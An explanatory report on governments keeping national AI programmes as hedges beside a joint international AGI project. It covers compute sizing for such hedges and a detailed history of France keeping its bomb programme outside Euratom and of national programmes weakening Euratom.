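# National AI programmes kept as insurance beside a joint international project

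## Joint AI projects and the national programmes members might keep

A joint frontier AI project is a body in which several states together develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems and share control of them. Its advocates hope to spread the cost, keep any government from controlling the technology alone and ease the pressure to race. Most such projects are only proposals. The closest to a working one is the European Future AI Initiative, a research lab that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. Among the proposals, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is unusually concrete and includes a draft treaty. It describes a project that several governments sponsor and oversee to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically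 useful work more cheaply than people can.

A state that joins a joint AI project would have to close its own laboratories only if the project had an exclusivity rule, which bars members from doing a given kind of work outside the project. Even then, a government might keep part of its national programme, openly or in secret, in case the joint project failed to meet its needs.

### What members would pool

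Pooling means putting money, computing power, staff and results under joint control. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), gives a similar list for the European lab: computing power, capital, data, expertise and talent.

Members can take back some contributions to a joint project more easily than others. A member can stop paying, though it will not recover what the project has already spent. The chips that train and run AI models have to be housed in some country, and that country's police can enter the building. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists seizing data centres on their own soil among other governments' last resorts if the United States, as host to an AI company, broke its promises to foreign investors. A member that houses some of a joint project's computers therefore has the beginnings of a national programme,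 even if it did not plan one.

Staff take home what they learn, including better training methods, and cannot unlearn it. Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are the most sensitive item because anyone with a full copy and enough chips can run the model without the people who built it.

### What counts as a hedge

A national programme is a frontier AI effort that one state controls. It is a hedge when that state keeps it as insurance in case the joint project fails, or excludes or threatens the state.

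The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states feared in the 1960s never appeared. Part of the answer was "nuclear hedging", a strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. The political scientist Vipin Narang later divided hedging into kinds. According to Shaw's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Narang defines "insurance hedging" as a strategy in which a state under acute threat relies on a great power's formal guarantee but shortens the time it would need to build a bomb, so that its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens".

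In the AI case, the joint project takes the place of the guarantee, and members may hedge against it. A declared hedge is known to the other members and the agreement permits or tolerates it, while the owner of a covert hedge hides it from them. Either kind may be a running programme that trains new models year after year, or only the means to start one.

| | Running programme | Capacity to start one |
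|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | A national laboratory or company trains its own frontier models with the other members' knowledge | A known stock of chips does commercial work and could switch to training |
| **Covert** | A hidden data centre trains models that the other members know nothing about | A state conceals chips, or copies of the joint project's weights and methods, for later use |

Capacity is the hardest of these to judge, because it doesn't show outsiders what the owner intends. Nuclear scholars use the term "latency" for the equivalent situation, in which a state has a working plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium but has not used it to make weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted 32 states that had ever possessed such plants. Ten of them had nuclear weapons at some point, 17 more had run weapons programmes, and only five had sought nothing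 but energy. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines hedging as latency plus intent. Intent is even harder to see in AI, since the chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a model. Any rich state with large data centres has some such capacity, whether or not it is hedging.

If a covert national programme is discovered, as often happens, its purpose is plain. Ten states tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded, according to *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book of the same name. That record may be a poor guide to covert AI programmes, because AI needs neither uranium nor a test site.

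### Why a company can serve as a national programme

Bostrom observed in 2025 that, as far as was publicly known, no national government or international organisation was running a frontier AI effort. Companies were developing frontier AI instead. If only state laboratories counted as national programmes, the United States would have had none, even though it had the leading developers.

The key factor is a government's power over companies on its territory. Bostrom notes that a host government can block a line of research or the sale of a product, and can require precautions against espionage. It can also buy shares, grant subsidies and tax breaks, or hinder competitors. It can even expropriate the company outright. Bostrom would like the United States to renounce this option, which implies that it still has it. A laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic could thus become an instrument of American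 policy without ever having been a government project. Mistral, a French company that trains its own large models, could serve French policy in the same way on a smaller scale.

A private company only loosely fits the idea of a national programme kept as insurance. It has foreign shareholders and customers, and staff who can resign, and a government that has never directed it may find in a crisis that it cannot. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its owner in California, so the British and US governments might each regard it as their own insurance.

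The other members of a joint project would struggle to tell a company's ordinary business from a hedge. The European lab's sponsors do not try to separate the two. The Élysée's announcement says Europe must keep supporting its existing companies while it builds the lab. Forethought would have the joint project contract development out to firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Companies under one member government's authority would then hold much of the project's know-how.

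### What members insure against

A member might fear four different misfortunes, and they do not all call for the same sort of hedge.

A stronger partner may shut a weaker member out of a joint project. To guard against this, Forethought proposes kill switches for the leaders of all founding members and encrypted weights that no member could unlock alone, so that the United States could not take over the data centres once AGI existed. The nuclear parallel is abandonment by an ally. Switzer reports that West Germany and Japan built up strong civilian nuclear industries partly as a hedge against it. He also criticises Narang's theory in a way that applies to AI. He argues that a state acts on its belief that its protector will keep its promise, and that the signed agreement is unimportant. On that reasoning, voting rights in a joint project would reassure a weaker member only as far as it expected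 the strongest member to respect them.

Insurance against exclusion can give a country leverage even if the country never uses it, but only if others know about it. According to Narang, as Shaw relates his account, Japanese leaders have hinted at building nuclear weapons whenever their country's security seemed in doubt, and each time the United States has reaffirmed its protection. Whitlark and Mehta make the same point about West Germany, which bargained hard over what it would get in return for forgoing the bomb. Forethought describes a similar threat for AI, in which America's allies would threaten to build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI" modelled on the European aircraft maker, to bring the United States into a joint project in the first place.

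A member may keep a national programme in case another member breaks out, meaning that it moves quickly from a permitted or hidden programme to a capability the members had agreed to keep joint. Members that kept the rules would then have nothing to counter it with. How bad this would be depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, the others can respond after the breach. Forethought also considers a world in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that world, a state that started its own programme on the day it discovered the breach would probably never catch up, so insurance against breakout has to exist beforehand. This motive is also the most likely to spread between members, because chips that a government buys for protection look to its partners like preparation for a breakout of its own. Whitlark and Mehta describe the same problem with enrichment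 plants, where a state that has no plans to build a bomb may still struggle to convince others of that.

The joint project may fail even if no member cheats. Forethought lists bureaucracy as a drawback of any multi-government project, and fears that it could lead to incompetence or to falling behind competitors. Bostrom doubts that international organisations, which he considers often slow, could run a competitive AGI effort at all. A member with this worry has little reason to hide its national programme, and a healthy domestic AI company may be enough insurance.

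The remaining fear is that the project will succeed but a member will be unable to use the results for defence. Forethought counts the power to ban especially dangerous uses of AI, and a weaker incentive to build dangerous military applications, among the advantages of a joint project. A defence ministry could see these as reasons to stay out. Open publication would not help the ministry, because a rival's armed forces can read the same papers. France faced an earlier form of this problem in the 1950s, when it kept its bomb programme outside Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Spare capacity would not be enough, because armed forces want systems in service. The defence motive therefore leads towards a running programme and, if the member is open about it, a defence exemption, which is a treaty clause that keeps military facilities or materials outside joint control and inspection.

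### How much compute a hedge needs

The size of a hedge largely decides what it is worth and how easily others can see it. The usual measure is compute, the processing power that a developer uses to train or run AI. One arithmetical operation by a computer is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI development, explains how to calculate that total from the hardware:

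total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed here is the chip's peak rate, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. Delays in memory and in the network between chips reduce utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

A run of 10^27 FLOP lasting a hundred days takes roughly 290,000 chips if each performs 10^15 operations per second at peak and runs at 40% utilisation. That peak speed is about that of NVIDIA's H100, a chip that came into wide use in 2023; technical notes under the name lone17 give the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds in a hundred days. At 30% utilisation the developer needs about 386,000 chips, and at 50% about 231,000.

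For comparison, the largest AI data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier runs have been growing roughly fivefold a year, so a run of 10^27 FLOP is probably no longer exceptional by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which on the same assumptions means 6,000 chips for 100 days.

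Newer chips change the numbers a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the second half of 2026 as the date for NVIDIA's Rubin chip. NVIDIA lists the chip's speed at several levels of precision, or bits per number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise.

| Chip and precision | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Chips for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation |
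|---|---|---|
| H100 class, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 290,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 72,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 16,500 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 8,300 |

The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are best cases. They assume that the developer can do the entire run in low-precision arithmetic without degrading the model, and that the chips still reach 40% of a much higher peak speed. The 16-bit row is the fair comparison with the H100, and it shows a three-quarters drop in the number of chips. Electricity use falls by just over half. By Epoch AI's formula for power draw, 290,000 H100s with their servers and cooling need about 400 megawatts. At NVIDIA's specification of 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, 72,000 Rubin chips would need about 180 megawatts.

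A state can also use fewer chips and train for longer. With 29,000 H100s it would finish the same run in a thousand days, but if the recent growth continued, the largest runs would by then be about eighty times bigger. Faster chips do not solve this problem. Epoch AI found that the speed of the hardware in training runs has risen by about 1.4 times a year, while developers have used about 1.7 times as many chips each year and trained for about 1.5 times as long. A member content with last year's capability can therefore insure itself more cheaply every year, in a smaller building that is easier to hide. But a member that wants to match the frontier has to keep buying chips and hiring engineers that the joint project could have used.

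The European lab is too new to show whether members of joint projects hedge or whether it matters when they do, so most of the evidence comes from older ventures in atomic energy, arms control and satellites.

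## How France kept its bomb programme outside Euratom, 1955 to 1960

Between 1955 and 1957 France prepared to build its own bomb while negotiating a joint atomic energy body, Euratom, with its fellow founding members West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. France signed the treaty in March 1957 with a defence exemption that kept Euratom's inspectors away from its weapons, and it tested its first bomb less than three years later. Its partners knew it meant to keep the right to arm, so the bomb programme was a declared hedge, though France hid much of the work.

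The six foreign ministers agreed to study the idea for Euratom at Messina in June 1955. Ten months earlier, the French parliament had rejected the European Defence Community, a planned joint army. According to Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, this was partly because influential people in France thought the treaty would rule out a French bomb. The six negotiated Euratom alongside a customs union, the Common Market. France cared more about Euratom and West Germany more about the Common Market, so each could offer to support the project the other wanted.

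### Why France wanted a joint body at all

Euratom's chief promoter was Jean Monnet, the Frenchman who had run the European Coal and Steel Community. His plan at first alarmed the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. Deschamps writes in *L'Euratom et les projets militaires de la France* that the commission's leaders feared having to put the country's scientific lead at the service of its neighbours. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commission, put the military programme first, and military work was hard to separate from civil work. France's five-year plan of 1952 aimed to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, in theory enough for six to eight bombs.

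France's nuclear programme was ahead of only its immediate neighbours' programmes. Skogmar puts it at about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth of America's. Its main gap was enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily. Highly enriched uranium can replace plutonium in an atomic bomb and is much better than plutonium for a hydrogen bomb. Enrichment was also enormously expensive. In 1956 the American plants used about 12% of the country's electricity output. France asked Britain for the technology at the end of 1954, and Britain refused a few weeks later because the Americans objected. The United States would sell only small amounts of enriched uranium, at a high price and with too little uranium-235 for weapons.

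The CEA gradually came to support a European body that might help pay for such a plant. The French government's defence committee had already settled the main lines of policy in March 1955 when, as Skogmar recounts, it approved some national military work and rejected a European nuclear force. It also accepted that France could not carry out a full civil and military programme alone, and asked the foreign minister to look for European partners. The national programme and the joint project therefore grew out of the same decision. Secret studies of a weapon had begun at the end of 1954, and secret funds followed in May 1955.

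The CEA's managers and much of the French political class expected the six to pay part of the cost of civil research, which would free French money for the bomb. According to Loth in *60 Years ago*, the French government that went to Messina also intended to keep nuclear weapons a national matter while getting the enriched uranium for them from a joint plant.

Euratom was also a way to supervise Germany. Under the Paris Agreements of October 1954, West Germany had promised not to make atomic weapons on its territory, but it was free to build a civil nuclear industry. Skogmar doubts that the promise was fully binding, since Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had tied it to a legal doctrine that releases states from their commitments when circumstances change. Euratom was to have a monopoly on buying and selling nuclear fuel. French Foreign Ministry officials wrote in a note of 21 December 1956 that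 this monopoly would stop Germany from developing nuclear power outside its European partners' supervision, for example by working directly with the United States.

### Billotte's letter and Spaak's moratorium

Monnet wanted a Euratom that would have ruled out a French bomb. On 18 January 1956 his Action Committee, a group of politicians and trade union leaders from the six countries, called for a body with exclusively peaceful aims that would own all nuclear fuel. Six days later the defence minister, General Pierre Billotte, sent a top secret warning to the premier, Edgar Faure, and the foreign minister, Antoine Pinay. In *Letter from Pierre Gaston Billotte to Edgar Faure* (1956), he objected that France would be giving up nuclear weapons while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went on making them. He argued that France would then depend on its allies for the arms it needed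 and have little influence in NATO, whereas even a modest arsenal might deter an attacker.

Billotte also argued that if France gave up atomic weapons, it would lose its "essential advantage" over Germany. If France later changed its mind, it would have no good argument for stopping Germany from doing the same. He did not ask for a bomb straight away, and wrote that a decision on whether to make one was "not even imminent". He wanted France to play an active part in Euratom as long as it kept the option of building a bomb.

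The letter reached an outgoing government, because Faure's cabinet had fallen in November. The Socialist Guy Mollet became premier on 31 January 1956. He told parliament that he and his party would try to keep France from ever using its right to make nuclear weapons, but he insisted on keeping that right. Hunt, in *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit …*, quotes him instructing the French negotiators that Euratom "will not be an obstacle" to a decision to build them. Hunt dates the instruction to 1955, but it was probably given in 1956, because Mollet was not premier until then.

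Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the talks, proposed a compromise to the other five foreign ministers on 26 April, in the *Letter from Paul-Henri Spaak* (1956), and described it as a purely personal suggestion. (Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, before the Messina conference.) The members would give up making atomic weapons for a set period, unless they unanimously agreed otherwise. After that, a state could start production only if at least two other members consented. Euratom would supply the fuel and apply the same controls as for civil uses. If fuel ran short and the members did not agree on a special allocation, the state would have to take the material for its bombs out of its civil share. Spaak warned that if some members were free to use atomic energy for military purposes, the whole control system might become ineffective and therefore useless.

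The French armed forces disliked even this. On 25 June Maurice Faure, the minister who led the French delegation, invited officers and officials to lunch to persuade them. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report of the luncheon (1956) records their fear that when the moratorium ended, "a web of diplomatic and technical provisions" would leave France free only in theory. They wanted a plan certain to lead to a weapons programme after five years. Faure and his legal adviser answered that the treaty should secure France's freedom, and that how France used that freedom was a separate matter. The guests nearly agreed on an interpretation of the moratorium under which the other members would have no say.

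| | Spaak's letter, April 1956 | Paris luncheon, June 1956 | Government's promise to parliament, July 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Making strategic and tactical atomic weapons | Making atomic weapons | Exploding a bomb, while military research goes on |
| **For how long** | A set period of unstated length | Three or four years | As long as France needs to develop a bomb |
| **Who decides afterwards** | The state, with the consent of at least two others | France alone | France alone, after consulting its partners |

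By July the moratorium no longer restricted anything France could do. Skogmar points out that France would not have had a weapon to test for four or five years anyway.

The US government favoured Spaak's proposal but did not say so publicly. Its ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, had warned in February that any hint of American support for disarming France would provoke fierce protest and defeat the treaty.

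### From the July debates to the Treaty of Rome

Mollet's government asked for a parliamentary debate before it signed anything, to avoid repeating the defeat of 1954. The National Assembly debated Euratom on 5, 6, 10 and 11 July 1956. Louis Armand, an engineer and senior figure at the CEA, made the case for working with other Europeans in his *Statement by Louis Armand on France's nuclear policy and on Euratom* (1956). Ministers gave the assurances in the table's last column and promised that Euratom would add to national programmes without replacing them. The deputies backed the project by 332 votes to 181, according to Loth and Skogmar, though the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' telegram of 13 July 1956 gives 186 votes against. In the telegram, the ministry told French diplomats that the deputies who had voted in favour would ratify the treaty if it matched what ministers had told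 them. French negotiators could now point to their parliament whenever a partner asked for more.

West Germany asked for more inspection, though it had stopped expecting France to renounce the bomb. At a meeting in Venice in May, German ministers had demanded that Euratom inspect military work exactly as it inspected civil work, because they thought anything less would breach the principle of equal treatment. Deschamps explains that Bonn feared France would use the secrecy of its weapons programme as a pretext for escaping the controls and exchanges of information that its partners had to accept, while those partners indirectly helped French weapons research. Skogmar adds the commercial worry that French officials could learn about German nuclear technology through Euratom while keeping their own know-how secret by labelling it military.

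The objection was fair, because the same reactors and scientists served both purposes, but not everyone who raised it cared mainly about equality. Franz Josef Strauss, Germany's minister for atomic energy, publicly opposed Euratom on free-market grounds but admitted in private that he wanted to keep a German weapons option open.

The talks had stalled by October. On 6 November Adenauer travelled to Paris during the Suez crisis. France and Britain had attacked Egypt to reverse its nationalisation of the Suez Canal, and the United States and the Soviet Union were forcing them to stop. Adenauer was already worried by an American plan to cut troop numbers in Europe, and he wanted the Common Market to succeed. He conceded in principle that Euratom would have no control over military work. In return, Mollet accepted exceptions to Euratom's monopoly on nuclear fuel and promised to work towards completing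 both treaties at the same time.

Suez also convinced many French politicians that the country could not rely on its American ally. The government soon went beyond keeping open the option of building a bomb. According to Deschamps, the CEA and the ministries for the armed forces and finance agreed on 30 November to speed up the nuclear programme and build atomic explosive devices. On 5 December a secret decree set up a committee inside the CEA on the military applications of atomic energy. An outline specification for a nuclear bomber followed about two weeks later.

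That same month, the French defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, told the American ambassador that French political leaders were now almost unanimously in favour of producing nuclear weapons. *Memorandum for Gerard Smith* (Isenbergh, 1956) relayed this news from the Paris embassy to Washington. The ambassador took it to mean that Mollet had dropped his pledge to work against producing them. The secret studies were already two years old by the time of the Suez crisis, but the crisis seems to have ended political resistance to the programme.

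Adenauer gave way fully in January 1957, when he accepted that controls on nuclear material would not apply to installations for a member's national defence. Ownership of the material was still unresolved. Mollet had asked him to let Euratom own all fissile material, partly to please the United States. According to the Foreign Ministry's December note, this meant that the explosive in a French bomb would belong to the Community, making Germany its part-owner. In February the six heads of government agreed on common ownership but gave states and firms an unlimited right to use the material, subject to safety rules. They signed the Euratom and Common Market treaties in Rome on 25 March 1957.

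### What Euratom's inspectors could and could not see

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) keeps the safeguards chapter, with modern names for the courts. Article 77 requires Euratom's Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Materials must be used as declared, but the use need not be peaceful, so a state that declared plutonium for weapons and then used it in weapons would comply. The first paragraph of Article 84 also bars the Commission from discriminating according to a material's intended use.

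Within those limits the Commission has strong powers. Anyone who runs a nuclear plant must declare its basic technical characteristics (Article 78) and keep records that account for all the material used or produced (Article 79). The Commission must approve the methods for chemically processing used fuel, the step that extracts plutonium. Under Article 81 its inspectors have access "at all times" to all places, data and people they need. If anyone opposes an inspection, the president of the Court of Justice must rule within three days, and in an emergency the Commission can itself order the inspection. Under Article 83 it can punish companies by issuing a warning, placing them under outside administration for up to four months, or withdrawing their nuclear material.

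France's exemption is in the third paragraph of Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty. Safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" while the materials "are in the course of being specially processed for this purpose", or afterwards, when the armed forces place or store them in a military establishment under an operational plan.

On a literal reading of the treaty, inspectors could count the uranium that went into a French reactor, the used fuel that came out and the plutonium that a chemical plant extracted from it. Once technicians began to shape that plutonium for a weapon, inspectors could no longer track it, and they would never see the bomb or the depot that held it. They also could not inspect weapon designs, calculations or preparations for a test, because the treaty's safeguards chapter covers only nuclear materials and the equipment and plants that handle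 them. A careful inspector might still have estimated by subtraction how much plutonium had gone to the armed forces.

In practice France had more freedom than that. The treaty does not define "specially processed", and both Deschamps and Skogmar describe the exemption as covering whole defence installations, or the whole defence sector. Skogmar concludes that France gained the right to look into the entire German nuclear industry, while Germany could look into only part of the French one, and France decided how large a part. Article 24 added secrecy rules for results of Euratom's own research that might harm a member's defence interests if disclosed.

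### What France declared and what it hid

Mallard (2014) argues in *Fallout* that nuclear treaty negotiators chose how clearly to write their rules, and that opacity was a strategy in the Euratom negotiations. In his account, the drawback emerged later, when new leaders took office and decided what the opaque rules meant.

The drafting of Euratom often left military uses unmentioned or unclear. Armand's subcommittee, which wrote the first draft on atomic energy, did not mention them, so as not to upset public opinion. The delegates removed suggestions on the subject from their main report just before publishing it in April 1956. Skogmar thinks the moratorium's vagueness suited the divided French cabinet. The French Foreign Ministry observed that some would welcome the ownership clause as a step towards a European arsenal, while others would fear it as a threat to the French one.

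The exemption itself, however, was public. French ministers had defended the right to arm in open debate, and anyone could read Article 84. Adenauer also knew about France's preparations in the spring of 1955, before the Messina conference. The secret parts were the funds of 1955, the agreement of 30 November 1956 and the committee of 5 December. Had the other members known about all three, they would have seen that, before the treaty was finished, the French government had moved from keeping an option to building a weapon. This knowledge probably would not have changed Adenauer's mind, since he had already conceded the principle and badly wanted the Common Market.

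### Would France have ratified without the exemption?

France would almost certainly have rejected a treaty that banned French weapons for good. In February 1956 Dillon called the chance of a permanent renunciation "extremely slight". The same week, René Mayer, Monnet's successor at the Coal and Steel Community, and Maurice Couve de Murville, then French ambassador in Washington, told the American secretary of state that France would never ratify such a treaty while other countries had the bomb. Monnet was more hopeful, provided the Americans stayed out of the argument.

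French officials had a reason to exaggerate the risk that parliament would reject the treaties, because a government can drive a harder bargain if its partners believe that its parliament will refuse. The ratification vote is better evidence of that risk. In July 1957 Bourgès-Maunoury, who had told the Americans about the new consensus on the bomb, was premier and asked the deputies to support the two treaties. The Assembly ratified them by 342 votes to 239, so they would have failed if 52 of the 342 had voted against. A ban on weapons would have broken the promises of July 1956 and could easily have turned that many deputies, although some may have valued the Common Market enough to vote for the package anyway.

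It is harder to judge whether the French parliament would have approved a treaty that let France build weapons but allowed Euratom to inspect them, as Bonn wanted and Spaak's letter implied. Parliament never voted on that question. Mollet's government might have tried to pass such a treaty before Suez, over the objections of the armed forces, but it would probably have lost after Suez.

The other five countries could have gone ahead without France, as the Italian prime minister suggested to Adenauer in early 1956, but they would have had little to pool. Strauss joked to American officials that Euratom without Britain would consist of five blind men and one half-blind man, meaning France. A member that far ahead of its partners can demand an exemption because the joint project is worth little without it. The United States would be in an even stronger position in a joint AI project.

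### Did the partners pay for the bomb?

France planned to save on civil research through Euratom and spend the savings on weapons. The money available for the bomb was the cost of the civil work that Euratom did in France's place, minus France's contribution to Euratom's budget. If Euratom did 30 million francs' worth of research that France had planned to do anyway, and France paid in 20 million, the French treasury saved 10 million. The finance ministry, which was a party to the secret agreement of 30 November, decided whether the armed forces received that 10 million.

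There is good evidence that French leaders intended this. Deschamps's *Differences in nuclear policy* also says that France aimed to share research costs so that it could concentrate on a national atomic shield. There is much less evidence that the plan worked. The largest saving would have come from the joint enrichment plant, which the six never built. In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for civil use abroad. In November the American authorities published a low price for it, which made a European plant look like a waste of money. The French Foreign Ministry called the new price a heavy blow and thought that Euratom would lose one of its main attractions without the plant. France decided to build its own plant, later located at Pierrelatte, at great expense.

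West Germany was therefore right about French intentions when it complained of indirect help, but it probably overstated the sums. Such help requires no breach of the rules. Inspectors track plutonium rather than money, so a member can spend what it saves through the joint project on weapons without diverting any declared material. A joint AI lab could subsidise its members' military programmes in the same way, by paying for research that their defence ministries would otherwise fund.

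### The first test and the doubts about cost

In April 1958 the French government decided to test a bomb in early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power that June and stepped up the work. France exploded its first bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960.

Eighteen days later an official finished a sceptical paper for Couve de Murville, who had become foreign minister. *Reflections on France's isolated pursuit of the constitution of an autonomous "deterrent"* (1960) put the cost of a few dozen bombs, and the aircraft to carry them, at up to 400 billion old francs (4 billion in the new francs France had just introduced). The force would be ready in 1963 or 1964 at best, and by then rockets would have overtaken aircraft, which were very vulnerable to anti-aircraft missiles. France would have "the power to cause harm", but nobody would believe that it would use that power and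 invite total retaliation.

Missiles would cost far more. The paper estimated 500 billion old francs to develop a medium-range rocket, which could not be ready before 1968, and another 400 to 600 billion to build 200 of them, for a total of 900 to 1,100 billion without warheads. Hydrogen warheads for so many rockets would cost several thousand billion more and might take ten years. By then the great powers could well have replaced the weapons France was copying.

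Any savings from Euratom would have been small compared with these figures. Sharing civil research could have helped France build a first bomb, but hardly the arsenal that the paper described as necessary for a real deterrent. The figures also show how a national programme that began as a modest option can grow. Billotte had argued in 1956 that even a small force might deter an aggressor, but in 1960 a Foreign Ministry official thought it would deter nobody.

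Couve de Murville still valued Euratom, mainly for its oversight of Germany. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Herter and the French Ambassador* records the ambassador saying that the new prime minister, Michel Debré, disliked it. On 15 March 1960 Couve de Murville wrote to Debré about plans to revise the treaty and warned him not to remove the controls on uranium and thorium. According to Hunt, he reasoned that without Euratom's controls, France would have to either give up enforcing Germany's promise not to make atomic weapons or support equivalent controls under the Western European Union, the defence pact that policed German rearmament. He feared that those controls would interfere with France's own weapons.

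## How national programmes weakened Euratom, 1958 to 1969

Euratom began work in January 1958 under a treaty that let France make weapons outside the joint body and let all six members continue their own civil nuclear programmes. The members paid for two five-year research plans and then failed to agree on a third. In December 1968 they kept Euratom going with a one-year budget, half of it for work that France would not join. National programmes did much to weaken Euratom, although cheap oil and American competition would have hurt it anyway.

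### How much the members pooled

Gérard (1969), in *The European nuclear research crisis*, gives the budgets as 1,075 million francs for 1958–62 and 2,274 million for 1963–67. Guzzetti (1995), in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, gives 215 million units of account, each worth one US dollar, for the first plan and 425 million, later raised to 430.5 million, for the second. At five francs to the dollar, their figures for the first plan match, but Gérard's figure for the second is about 6% higher than Guzzetti's raised figure.

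The six member states spent much more on their national nuclear programmes than on Euratom. According to *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), an article in the European Communities' monthly bulletin, *Communauté européenne*, Euratom's research programme received less than 12% of what the six spent on nuclear research. Their contributions to Euratom over ten years came to about $650 million, roughly what they spent on national programmes in 1967 alone.

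Euratom's *Dépenses nucléaires des pays de la Communauté* (1966) breaks nuclear spending down by country. The figures below are for 1964, in millions of dollars, and leave out investment in power stations.

| | Public spending at home | Contributions to European and international bodies | Contributions as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 414.0 | 30.0 | 7% |
| **West Germany** | 133.0 | 36.7 | 22% |
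| **Italy** | 27.2 | 27.8 | 51% |
| **Netherlands** | 16.7 | 8.1 | 33% |
| **Belgium** | 13.3 | 13.1 | 50% |
| **Luxembourg** | 0.004 | 0.2 | 98% |
| **All six** | 604.2 | 116.0 | 16% |

Italy and Belgium put half their nuclear money into joint bodies, while France put in 7% of its own. A bad year for Euratom therefore mattered much more to Italy than to France.

The growth of national programmes did not at first reduce Euratom's income. Between 1962 and 1964 the six member states raised their domestic nuclear spending by 45% and their contributions to Euratom by 42%. France raised its domestic spending by 55% but its contributions by only 20%. The French figures do not separate civil from military work, so the nuclear weapons programme may account for part of the rise in domestic spending.

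At first, Euratom had trouble spending even the money it had. The governments were slow to decide on the Joint Research Centre (Euratom's own laboratories), and most of its investment came after mid-1960. Euratom carried 20.5 million units of account over from its first plan to its second.

### Fair return and the scattered research centre

The treaty fixed each member's share of the research budget. France and West Germany each paid 30%, Italy 23%, Belgium 9.9%, the Netherlands 6.9% and Luxembourg 0.2%. The smaller members had expected this money to create a European nuclear industry with a place for their own firms. Once France and West Germany were building national industries, they were best placed to turn Euratom's research into reactors and sales.

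Italy and the Benelux countries responded by demanding a fair return, meaning that Euratom should spend as much in their territory as they paid in. In Guzzetti's account, France answered that the imbalance was older than Euratom, and that the smaller members could expect to gain knowledge but contracts should go to the most experienced centres.

Deschamps, in *Why the EAEC failed*, blames fair return for the division of the Joint Research Centre among four countries. Its largest site was at Ispra in Italy. Karlsruhe in West Germany worked on plutonium, Geel in Belgium on precise measurement, and Petten in the Netherlands had a reactor for testing materials. Guzzetti adds the practical reason that Euratom saved time and money by taking over national centres already built or under construction. France was to have handed over a centre at Grenoble, but it never reached an agreement with Euratom.

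Fair return worked well for Italy. The second plan set aside 75 million units of account for Ispra and 57 million for Orgel, the reactor project on which most of Ispra's laboratories worked. The total of 132 million exceeded Italy's contribution of about 98 million, although some of the Orgel money may have gone to firms outside Italy. When ministers revised the plan in 1965, they moved another 34.8 million to Ispra from other projects.

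### Researchers who stayed at home

Nuclear specialists were scarce, and Euratom had to compete for them with its own member states. The second plan called for the Joint Research Centre's staff to grow from about 1,500 at the start of 1963 to 2,530 five years later. Gérard reports a complaint by Euratom's supporters that certain governments, protective of their sovereignty, did not release enough good researchers, engineers and technicians. He names no government and gives no numbers, so the charge is hard to check.

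Guzzetti describes a less deliberate way in which national programmes weakened Euratom. Euratom paid very well, but scientists were reluctant to move, and national laboratories seemed to offer safer careers while governments argued about Euratom's future. On this account, the national programmes kept researchers away by offering an alternative, which became more attractive with every quarrel over Euratom's budget. A joint AI lab might find recruitment even harder, since private AI companies could outbid it.

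### The war of the reactor types

The members also disagreed about which type of reactor to build. The American type used ordinary ("light") water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons, and it needed enriched uranium, which only the United States supplied to the West's civil market. French and British reactors ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the fuel. Guzzetti thinks France chose natural uranium almost entirely to stay independent of the United States.

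In November 1958 Euratom and the United States agreed to bring roughly a million kilowatts of American-type reactor capacity into operation, most of it by the end of 1963. Euratom later supported seven power stations, six of American design and one of British. France was thus paying 30% of a research budget that helped its competitors. The Euratom Commission, the body's executive, tried to stay neutral. In 1966 it said that no proven reactor type had a decisive advantage, which satisfied nobody and left the choice to the governments.

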